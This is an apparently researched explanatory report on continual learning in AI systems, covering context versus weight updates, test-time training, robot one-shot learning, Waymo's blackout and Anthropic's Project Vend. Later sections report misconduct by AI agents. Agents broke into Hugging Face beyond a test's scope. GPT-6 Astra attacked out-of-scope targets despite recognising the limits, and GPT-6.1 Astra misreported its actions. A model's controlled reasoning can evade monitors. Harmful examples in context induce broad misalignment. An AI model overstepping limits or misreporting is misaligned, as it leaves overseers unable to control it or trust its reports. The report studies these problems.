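Both studies mostly measured work within a single long task, so they don't show that experience on earlier tasks improves an agent's performance on later ones. An experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer. A model practised storing and recalling large amounts of data, and a program used records of the model's attempts to improve a page of instructions for it. The instructions raised accuracy on new tasks of the same kind by up to 35.9 percentage points, with no change to the model's weights. But the process required repeated practice and a separate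 set of scored tasks for choosing the best instructions, and agents in practical use seldom have either.

The order of experiences may matter as well. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models retained several tasks presented in one context. The tasks used Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. Some models, like people, retained a task better when practice on it was spread out, and retention was best at a particular spacing. An agent can't choose the order in which its work arrives, but a harness could bring old examples back into the context at intervals. It is not known whether this would help with tasks as messy as the sales or survival tasks.

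It is also unclear how much the best models of late 2026 would gain. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on other leaderboards, but the top three for Continual Learning Bench are still Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 systems from June. Snorkel AI is working on human scores for some tasks, but there are none yet, so nobody knows whether a gain of 25% is poor by human standards. None of the twelve systems updates its weights, so the benchmark has not yet compared learning from context with retraining.

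## What does changing the weights add that context cannot?

To compare learning from context with retraining, researchers have to give a model the same information both ways and then ask it the same questions. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford did this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, on facts they had invented so that the model couldn't already know them.

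### The same facts by two routes

One dataset, from earlier work, has 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as with Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For others, the examples include both orders. In the test, the model reads a description of a celebrity whose name always came first in training and has to pick the name from four options.

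With the whole dataset in its context, Gemini got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it got almost none right, although guessing would have scored about 25%. It chose names that had followed a description in training, which the correct names never had.

This is probably because training on "B's mother is A" adjusts the weights to produce A after B, which does little to make B more likely after A. When the sentence is in the context, the model can read both names as it answers and connect them in either direction.

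The other three datasets used nonsense words. One had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and another had 69 pairs of statements, each pair implying a third statement. The largest had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. In-context learning beat fine-tuning on all three, by a lot on the paired statements and by less on the comparisons and articles. Neither method did well when the articles gave only one fact about a category.

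A smaller version of Gemini did better with fine-tuning than with context on some questions. Fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversed facts in the articles, perhaps because other sentences supported the same conclusion. When the task was to apply an invented mathematical procedure, context did better with few examples, but only fine-tuning improved steadily with more examples. The main results come from a single model that is now old, and Lampinen and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering.

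The researchers then combined the methods by having Gemini write out what followed from the documents in its context and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model now often did better than the one with the documents in its context. It could also answer without the documents, whereas a model that relies on context has to read them again in every session. Several of the newer methods are also based on drawing inferences in context and then storing them in the weights.

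### How new training damages old knowledge

The drawback of storing something in the weights is catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first observed it in tiny networks over 35 years ago, according to Transformer, and it still occurs in large models.

Suppose a network with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned task A, which is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. Task B is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on B changes only w₁, because w₂ is multiplied by zero, and continues until w₁ reaches 3. The network now gets B right but outputs 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. Training didn't find those weights because it included no examples of A.

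IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the standard remedies into three strategies, and all of them work on this tiny network to some extent:

- Replay mixes old examples into the new training. Training on A and B together can find the weights 3 and −1, but it requires keeping the old data or generating a substitute.
- Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered before. If the penalty counts as much as the error on B, w₁ stops at 2 and the network is off by 1 on both tasks.
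- Adding capacity leaves the old weights alone. A third weight of 2, active only in task B, makes both answers correct, provided that the network can tell which task it is facing.

In-context learning might help with that last condition. In a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan presented the hypothesis that a model can target its weight updates better if it uses its context to infer the current task.

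Some forgetting is also temporary. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on a test of common sense fell by 8 percentage points during training on something else, then returned almost to its starting level. The company is describing its own research on one unusual training method, which involves trying random changes to the weights. According to the newsletter Turing Post, a 2026 survey found that current methods for continual learning work only in limited settings.

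### Test-time training

Test-time training limits the damage by making the weight change temporary. Before a model answers a puzzle, software turns the puzzle's worked examples into extra training data and briefly fine-tunes the model on it. After the model answers, the software can restore the original weights.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a Llama model with about a billion weights on eight puzzles from ARC, the coloured-grid benchmark. The model solved none from context alone, and test-time training raised its success rate to 10%. SEAL, a method from MIT, reached 72.5%. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a model using SEAL writes its own training data and determines how best to learn from it. To prepare the model, the developers fine-tune copies of it on different drafts of this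 data and reward the drafts that improve a copy's score.

The researchers excluded puzzles that stayed unsolvable under standard settings, so these rates are higher than they would be on a random selection. The 0% for context is also weak evidence about larger models, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 solves nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 with fixed weights. Test-time training seems most useful when a model is too small to learn well from context.

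Another version, TTT-E2E, trains the model on a long text while it reads, so that the weights store some of the text's information. Its developers write on NVIDIA's site that they found no limit to how well it scales with longer contexts. All their models had 3 billion weights, so it is unclear whether this holds for much larger ones.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation is meant to make what a model learns from its context permanent by training one copy of the model to match another. The teacher copy has useful material in its context, such as a worked solution or a manual, while the student copy has only the question. The student writes an answer, and the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each next token, then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After enough questions, the student should answer somewhat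 as if it had the material.

Behrouz and colleagues tested one version on Qwen3-8B with competition math problems. The model's score rose from 73.8% to 76.6% on AIME 2024 and from 42.4% to 45.1% on HMMT 2025, but fell from 68.1% to 67.4% on AIME 2025. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 2024 gain is less than one extra problem solved, averaged over 16 attempts.

The student can also copy habits that make sense only for the teacher. A teacher that already has the solution rarely expresses doubt. Behrouz and colleagues cite work by Jeonghye Kim and others in which students trained this way stopped expressing uncertainty, and their performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems fell by up to 40%. Other researchers found that repeated rounds could leak the teacher's private material or make training collapse.

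### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz and colleagues' own method adds new capacity to self-distillation and runs on a schedule. They put a version of the paper online in September 2025, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented it more widely on 27 October 2026. The model has a chain of memory blocks, some of which update often and others rarely. A sleep cycle works as follows:

1. When a fast block is due for an update, the software calculates the update but doesn't apply it yet. The unchanged model acts as the teacher.
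2. The student is a copy with the update applied, the fast block's temporary weights cleared, and a small set of new weights added to a slower block. Only these new weights are trained, to make the student's output match the teacher's.
3. The student also gets the openings of texts that the teacher wrote, and earns rewards for continuing them with the same meaning and similar wording.
4. The software applies the update to the working model, clears the temporary weights and switches on the new ones.
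5. In a phase called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has read, with randomly chosen parts of the network switched on to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software fine-tunes separate copies on selected pieces and rewards the model for the pieces that help.

Dreaming therefore needs a way to measure whether a copy has improved, but an office may have no test questions about last week's work. Search Engine Journal also notes that, according to Google's post, the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people set.

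One test measured how well a model could answer questions about passages it had read earlier, with the passages no longer in its context. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9 | 46.2 |

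Plain fine-tuning barely helped, much as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. Dreaming, in which the model practises on material it has written itself, accounts for 13.2 of the 17 points that the full framework gained on single passages. The comparison doesn't include a model with the passage still in its context, so it shows that the trained model retained some knowledge but not how much it lost.

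On AIME 2024, the consolidation phase (steps 1 to 4) raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, which was 2.6 points higher than with ordinary self-distillation. On the ARC puzzles, the full framework scored 80%. If each method had five attempts at each of the eight puzzles, the framework succeeded 32 times and SEAL 29 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The most relevant test for forgetting used Kalamang and Manchu, two languages that the models had not seen in pretraining. When the models learned one language after the other, the context-only version lost most of its gains, and the fine-tuned version forgot at least one of the languages. The version with three stages of consolidation translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately. The base models had at most 8 billion weights. A commercial model with a million-token context might keep the materials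 for both languages in its context, and the experiment doesn't compare the framework with that option.

Sleep also takes four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of training steps, but Behrouz and colleagues report that fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores.

### Can a frozen model keep learning without limit?

These experiments only add a few facts or improve an existing skill. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model trained by imitation can't build whole new fields of knowledge through context alone.

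Byrnes's examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero, which started with random weights and became an expert at board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends twenty years in a new career. These learners develop new ways of thinking, build others on top of them, and can discover things that no expert has shown them.

Suppose developers train a transformer to predict a game-playing network's moves as that network improves over a million training steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue the imitation. The game-playing network improved because its weights kept changing. To keep up, the transformer would have to compute the effects of all those changes using only its activations, the temporary values it produces as it processes its input. It would in effect have to run a second large learning algorithm inside itself.

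Byrnes accepts that in-context learning may imitate a small number of weight updates, but he doesn't expect it to imitate millions, even if the model can reason in writing. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could, because it could consider every possible program, but a transformer can represent far fewer. In practice, finding out what a large learning algorithm would learn requires running it and letting its weights change.

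For the same reason, Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person who has spent a month learning introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not one who has spent years developing a field absent from its training data. He also expects that a model given a giant textbook of a wildly unfamiliar science in its context could not understand, criticise and extend it. He doesn't claim that this limit makes language models unintelligent or rules out superintelligence.

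One objection is that notes and documents accumulate too. If a model reserves half of a million-token context for its current work and adds 10,000 tokens of notes a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, they take 500 days, and the model can keep details in files it opens only when needed. New models could also start with old models' notes and condense them. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes the related hope that a context could hold an employee's first six months at work, though Patel favours learning from deployment.

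Byrnes replies that notes store information without necessarily creating new ways of thinking. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a world expert. Scientists pass on their fields in writing, but each new scientist's brain changes while learning from the books. If much of the improvement comes from replacing the model every few months, that improvement still depends on changing weights.

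Another objection is that leading models also go through reinforcement learning, so they no longer learn only by imitation. For AdA and ORBIT, this training rewarded success across several attempts. This is a good reply to the claim that models have only learned to copy, but a weaker one to the claim about capacity, because the model still has to work with fixed weights once training ends.

However, fixed weights don't rule out unlimited learning in principle. A computer's processor is also fixed, yet it can run any program if it has enough memory. Similarly, an agent with files can store and revise programs. It is still unclear whether an agent can learn a large new field this way in a reasonable time. If the agent wrote a program to train another neural network, Byrnes would count that as learning through weight updates.

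The empirical premise is that gains from context level off when a subject is far enough from a model's training data, however good the notes are. Researchers could test this by writing texts about an invented science with ten levels, each depending on concepts from the level before. One copy of a model would keep its weights fixed but could use all the texts and its own notes. Another would get the same texts and could also update its weights, using the same total amount of computing. Both would then try new problems at every level, including some that require extending the theory.

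If the fixed copy stopped improving at level 4 while the other continued to level 10, that would support Byrnes. If both improved equally, his premise would look doubtful, at least for subjects of that size. Most models did badly on CL-bench's new mathematical systems, but this is only a hint because the benchmark didn't test weight updates for comparison.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

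Others share Yejin Choi's worry that safety tests done before release won't remain valid for a model that keeps changing. "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust," Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's publication. He warned that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users. Chan notes that many evaluation and alignment techniques (alignment means making a model behave as intended) assume a single static model.

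If a company gave 1,000 customers their own copies of a model and updated each copy's weights every night, it would create 365,000 versions in a year. The safety tests before release would have covered only the original model. Testing every version in full would probably cost too much, so someone would have to decide how much a model can change before it needs testing again.

Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour, because context also changes what a model does. But people can read a context and correct a false note in it. In Anthropic's Pokémon test, correcting one false note was enough to get the agent to the next town.

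A false belief stored in the weights is hard to correct because it isn't written in any one place. Search Engine Journal observes that a fact is easy to fix before a sleep cycle moves it into long-term weights. Afterwards, fixing it means removing one fact without damaging the others, which is still an open research problem. A developer could restore a copy of the model saved before the mistake, but would also lose everything useful the model had learned since.

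Weight updates can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A model that learned from an overconfident teacher might score higher on familiar problems but stop warning users when it is unsure. To catch this, developers would need to retest the model's old skills and safety behaviour before deploying the updated version.

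## What happens when deployed systems meet conditions nobody prepared them for?

Retesting an updated model covers only the situations that testers think of. Once the system is in use, it may face others, such as a city's traffic lights going out or a customer proposing a contract that turns out to be illegal. The system then has to detect that its usual approach no longer fits and learn from the information available at the time.

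### Robots that learn from one demonstration

A robot usually needs retraining for every new task. Even moderately complex tasks take tens to hundreds of hours of new data, according to *Introducing S1*, a post by the robotics company Skild AI. In the summer of 2026, three groups reported robots that could learn a task from a single demonstration.

In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to build small circuits in 20 of the task's 80 configurations, which differ in their parts and order of assembly. In the test, the robot was given a video of a person building one of the other configurations by hand. The instruction, "assemble circuit", was the same for every configuration, so only the video showed what to build. The robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. A version with a simpler kind of memory never succeeded, because it picked up the wrong parts or assembled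 them in the wrong order.

Six successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%. The test was also only modestly new, since the robot had practised with the same kind of kit and had trained on human videos paired with robot movements.

RoboTTT is a borderline case of in-context learning because it uses a form of test-time training. At every time step, it adjusts the weights of small extra networks to store what the robot has just seen and done. These changes last for only one attempt.

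Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a clearer case, with no weight changes. A person demonstrates a task for 3 to 12 seconds, the recording goes into the model's 30-second context, and the robot tries the task. It succeeded 59% of the time on average over ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten small weight updates on five minutes of data raised the average to 83%.

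Generalist AI hadn't trained the model to learn from demonstrations. But it chose the test tasks without regard to what was in the training data, so some may have been close to tasks the model had practised. The company compares this kind of learning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows", and describes skills learned in context as more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

Skild AI's model, S1, attempted longer and less familiar tasks, such as potting a plant and cooking a pancake, which the company says were not in its training data. Skild AI trained two versions on the same 100,000 hours of data, one prompted with a video and the other with written instructions. On unfamiliar tasks, the video version completed 66% of steps and the text version completed 9%.

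People stepped in after each failure so that the robot could attempt the next step, and Skild AI gives no success rate for whole tasks. If each step had an independent 66% chance of success, the robot would finish a ten-step task without help only 1.6% of the time (0.66¹⁰). The company's longest tasks have dozens of steps. One demonstration in context helped about as much as 380 training demonstrations, but further training on 2,000 demonstrations did better, raising the written-instruction version to 86%.

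S1 still worked when objects were up to 30 cm from their positions in the demonstration, and when similar objects replaced them. It did much worse when the new layout required it to switch arms for half of its actions. The demonstration apparently has to contain roughly the right plan.

In all three experiments, a person had already recognised that the task was new and shown the robot what to do. Jiang and colleagues also tested an unexpected disruption, in which a person removed a part that the robot had just fitted to a toy car. RoboTTT put the part back in 33 of 40 trials, compared with 21 for a model that used only current input. However, its training had included 30 minutes of such interruptions.

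The models also differed in how they handled their own mistakes, which matters because a robot can't adapt to a failure it doesn't detect. When the drill missed a screw, RoboTTT raised its arm and tried again, while the comparison models went on to the next stage as if the screw were in place.

### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates hundreds of robotaxis. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopped with their hazard lights on, some in the middle of an intersection, where other drivers had to swerve around them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Waymo paused the service that evening and had resumed it by the next evening.

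Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and it says they handled 7,000 dark signals successfully during the outage. But a car occasionally requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the outage caused a spike in these requests, which delayed the responses.

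A small overload is enough to cause long delays. Suppose a remote team can answer 10 requests a minute and normally gets 5. If a blackout raises that to 30, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 20 minutes for an answer.

Asking for help works well when only a few cars have a problem at once. A blackout gives many cars the same problem at the same time, and this one also knocked out mobile networks. Stopping is not always safe either. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of stopped robotaxis obstructing a city during an earthquake, flood or fire.

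Waymo's cars, by contrast, are not known to rely on in-context learning. The company responded to the outage with a software update and better emergency procedures, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). Engineers can test an update before giving it to every car, but it comes too late for the event that prompted it. Cars that learned from context might have adapted after the first few intersections, but each might also have reached its own untested conclusion in the middle of traffic.

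### A shopkeeper that kept giving discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. It kept notes because the full history wouldn't fit in its context. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work.

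Claudius did adapt to its customers. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others placed similar orders, and Claudius began selling what it called "specialty metal items". When another employee suggested pre-orders, it announced a service to take them.

Claudius repeated mistakes even after people had pointed them out. One employee questioned a 25% staff discount when staff made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed, announced a plan to abolish discount codes, and was offering them again within days. A customer pointed out that the shop was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where it was free, but Claudius kept selling it at that price.

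The discounts are more instructive because Claudius had stated the right lesson. It may have lost the lesson when its context changed, or the lesson may have still been in context but influenced it less than the next friendly request. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree. If so, better notes alone would not have solved the problem.

Anthropic made many changes for a second phase, which it described in December 2025. It used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering requests for new products. Losing weeks largely disappeared.

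People studied the first phase and built its lessons into the second. Since the models, tools and instructions all changed, these results aren't evidence that Claudius learned from its mistakes. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes and compares them to the procedures that give a company institutional memory.

Adding a second agent as Claudius's manager worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

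Both agents still had trouble with unfamiliar situations. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, the agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law against onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone.

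In both cases, the agents backed down once someone explained the problem. Correction through context worked, but a person had to spot the problem first. The models are from 2025, and the experiments have continued. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop to test AI with responsibility for the whole business, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

### When a wrong adaptation costs more than a failure

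The sharpest fall in the first shop's value came from the metal cubes. Claudius had responded to real demand, but it quoted prices without researching costs and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. If it had failed to find a supplier, the shop would have missed some sales but kept its money.

The harm from an agent's mistake depends on how much damage each action does and how many actions the agent takes before anyone notices. People usually notice quickly when an agent stops working. If an invoicing agent stops with an error on Monday morning, the company may lose a few hours of work. But if the agent misreads a new tax rule and sends 50 wrong invoices a day until a review on Friday evening, the company has 250 invoices to correct. People also have less reason to check an agent that seems confident. A mistake can persist if the agent saves it in its notes, as in Continual Learning Bench,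 or takes a partial success as confirmation, as in ARC-AGI-3.

Stopping can be worse than guessing when other people depend on the system to keep working, as drivers in San Francisco did. The choice between the two should therefore depend on the action. An agent can safely guess how to lay out a report, because the reader can change it. But it shouldn't guess where customers should send their money, as Claudius did when, for a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

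### Knowing when to ask

A simple rule for asking compares two costs. An agent should ask for help if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that its plan is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of asking. If a wrong order would cost $2,000 and a question takes up $20 of someone's time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. An agent that puts the chance at 0.5% will go ahead, even if the true chance is 30%.

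In its first month, Claudius could ask Andon Labs questions for free, so it should have asked whenever it had even slight doubt about a price. It still offered prices below cost. Making questions cheaper doesn't help an agent that badly underestimates its chance of being wrong.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. But good calibration overall can hide bad calibration in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on 1,000 tasks, of which 950 are familiar and 50 are not. If it gets 931 of the familiar tasks and 19 of the unfamiliar ones right, it looks perfectly calibrated because it is right on 950 of the 1,000, even though it is right on only 38% of the unfamiliar tasks.

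A test of whether models recognise novelty has to report results on unfamiliar tasks separately. It also has to include tasks where the right response is to go ahead without asking, because otherwise a model that always asks would get a perfect score.

OpenAI reports some progress on models asking for clarification. According to its September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. On an internal OpenAI test, Astra made misleading claims about its capabilities 4.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

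That matters because a model that overestimates what it can do is unlikely to ask for help. But the two rates don't separate familiar from unfamiliar situations, and they measure what the model says about itself, which may differ from how it assesses a plan. Earlier models rarely refused a task in CL-bench, so nearly all of their failed answers looked like finished work.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by requiring a check for certain actions, however confident the agent is. Claudius's price checks worked this way. Anthropic also gave it no means of paying for purchases, so it always had to go through a person to buy anything. The agent doesn't have to recognise that a situation is new for such a rule to apply, but someone has to decide in advance which actions need a check, and nobody had thought of onion futures.

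Checks also have drawbacks. Claudius's prices rose and its delivery times got longer, although Anthropic considers both more realistic. If a person has to approve every check, a large fleet of agents could overload its reviewers, as the blackout overloaded Waymo's.

### When no permitted method works

Some tasks turn out to be impossible within the limits a user has set. The agent can then report failure, ask for wider permission or look for a way around the limits. A more adaptable agent will find more ways around them.

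In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to complete their assignment. OpenAI later built a test to see whether a model would go beyond its authorized target when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, the extra protections OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

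This is a large improvement on one test, and other OpenAI results are consistent with it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. It also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Monitors that read this reasoning may therefore miss more of the misbehaviour that remains.

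A model that stays within its limits in all of 100 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. The setting matters even more than the number of attempts. Sol failed only 0.29% of the time on OpenAI's internal benchmark for getting around restrictions, so its 48% failure rate on the other test was specific to that kind of situation.

The UK government's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking in its own simulations. Astra attacked simulated software suppliers without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The simulations ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the institute noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected its behaviour.

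Skill could explain part of the difference, because the institute counted completed attacks and a weaker model may try one and fail. OpenAI's training after the Hugging Face incident may also have taught Astra to respect limits only in similar situations. Either way, the 0% result doesn't establish that Astra will stay within its limits in a new setting.

The next version did not keep the improvement. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

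Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

Working around faults conflicts with respecting deliberate restrictions because the two can look the same to an agent. A server may refuse a connection because it is broken or because someone has blocked access. A good worker would try another route in the first case and stop in the second. An agent new to a workplace may have nothing in its context that shows which case it is in.

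Stating every limit in the prompt would help with honest confusion of this kind, but it wouldn't be enough to prevent the behaviour the AI Security Institute observed. In some runs, Astra kept attacking after the instructions had stated that anything not on the list was out of scope. In others, it recognised in its reasoning that an action was outside the limits but went ahead because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

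## Can a model pick up harmful behaviour or skills from context alone?

A model doesn't always stay within the limits stated in its prompt, and other material in its context can make its behaviour more harmful without any change to its weights.

Context can change a model's inclinations, its knowledge of how to do things, and its strategy for earning a reward such as a high rating. A customer-service agent that has read a string of rude replies may become rude itself. If it has read a manual on picking locks, it may be able to explain how to pick one. If refunds have always earned it five stars, it may start giving refunds to everyone. A safeguard against one of these changes may not prevent the others. For example, removing dangerous texts from the training data won't stop an agent from learning to give everyone refunds because they earn high ratings.

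### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows from narrow harmful examples. Researchers first observed it after fine-tuning, when models trained on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that examples in a prompt can have the same effect. They attribute this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and the effect grew when they told models to prioritise the context.

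The prompts in that work repeated a pattern of questions and harmful answers, then left a space for the model's next answer, so they both exposed the model to harmful text and invited it to continue the pattern. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated these two influences. They took risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports from published datasets, and drew ten sets of eight answers for each subject. One version of the prompt presented the eight answers as the assistant's own replies to users, while the other presented them word for word as excerpts from documents the model could consult.

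Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions, 35 of which had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers. Gemini gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the financial advice was presented as its own earlier replies, compared with 0.6% when it was presented as documents. For the sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap was nearly as large on the 35 unrelated questions. For example, one question was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home when the harmful advice was presented as its own replies, but suggested learning a few phrases of the language when the same advice was presented as documents.

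Two people graded 320 of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them, and they found much the same gap. A further experiment, with a single set of financial advice, tested which features of the prompt made the difference:

| How the prompt presented the financial advice | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| The assistant's own replies, with a space for the next one | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
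| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| A log of an assistant's past replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in their style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had no effect when the prompt labelled the answers as bad examples. The request to continue wasn't enough either. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to continue in the style of safe advice of the same length, it gave no harmful answers. The context had to contain harmful behaviour and present it as something to continue.

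Gemini gave harmful answers about 30% of the time on the original prompts, which did not ask it to continue in a reckless style. Liu and colleagues accept that when a prompt did explicitly ask for this, the model may simply have been following instructions. The risk also arises in practice, because developers often put worked examples or records of an agent's earlier work into its context, and the model may continue the behaviour they show.

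The effect varied greatly between models. xAI's Grok 4.1 gave harmful answers 10.9% of the time when the financial advice was presented as its own replies. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed almost no effect with financial advice and a weak one (6.2%) with examples that stated false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no harmful answers, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from each. A model with a true rate of about 9% could still give no harmful answers in 32, so these three models may not differ much from Grok.

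Grok's responses to the same text also depended on where the text came from. When asked to continue in the style of financial advice from its own earlier turns, Grok gave harmful answers 35.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% when the advice came from a tool such as a search function. Gemini's rates were high in both cases, at 52.4% and 44.8% respectively. A developer who merges tool results and past replies into one block of text therefore removes a distinction that protects some models.

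More examples didn't always make the effect stronger. With one set of financial examples, Gemini's rate fell from about 40% with two to eight examples to 7.8% with 64, as it refused more often. Other researchers have found that very large numbers of harmful examples can overcome a model's refusals, so a longer list isn't reliably safer.

### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with biological weapons can leave the relevant texts out of its training data or try to erase the knowledge afterwards ("unlearning"). Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that neither is enough for a model that learns well from context.

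Their argument uses a harmless example. Suppose a model knows that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer wants it to know nothing about tigers and removes that concept perfectly. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, and the developer can't remove those without damaging its knowledge of zebras. A user can still define a tiger in the prompt, perhaps under another name, and the model can reason about tigers again.

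Perfect unlearning would produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forbidden material. But even a model that has never seen the material can learn it from a prompt, so better unlearning methods can't solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments and don't establish how much a given model can recover. The harder it is to build the missing knowledge from what the model still knows, the more the user has to supply.

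In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some, they filtered out documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models had little of this knowledge but did as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. Even fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of relevant text largely failed to restore the knowledge.

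The researchers then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that a model can find a missing fact on a page, but not that it can use the fact to carry out a difficult project. The Kalamang experiments are better evidence that context can supply a skill, because the models translated a language that was nearly absent from their training data.

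O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a dangerous document could also read it without the model. How much the model adds depends on how much work it takes to use the document after reading it. Models tested on CL-bench in February 2026 often ignored or misused parts of long documents, which would limit their help with a complicated task. They will be able to help more if they get better at learning from documents, even if their training data contains no more dangerous information than before.

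Further training can make it harder for a model to use such material. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Models trained this way had trouble with the biology questions even when the answer was in the prompt. But none of the defences worked when an attacker could both fine-tune the model and supply the documents.

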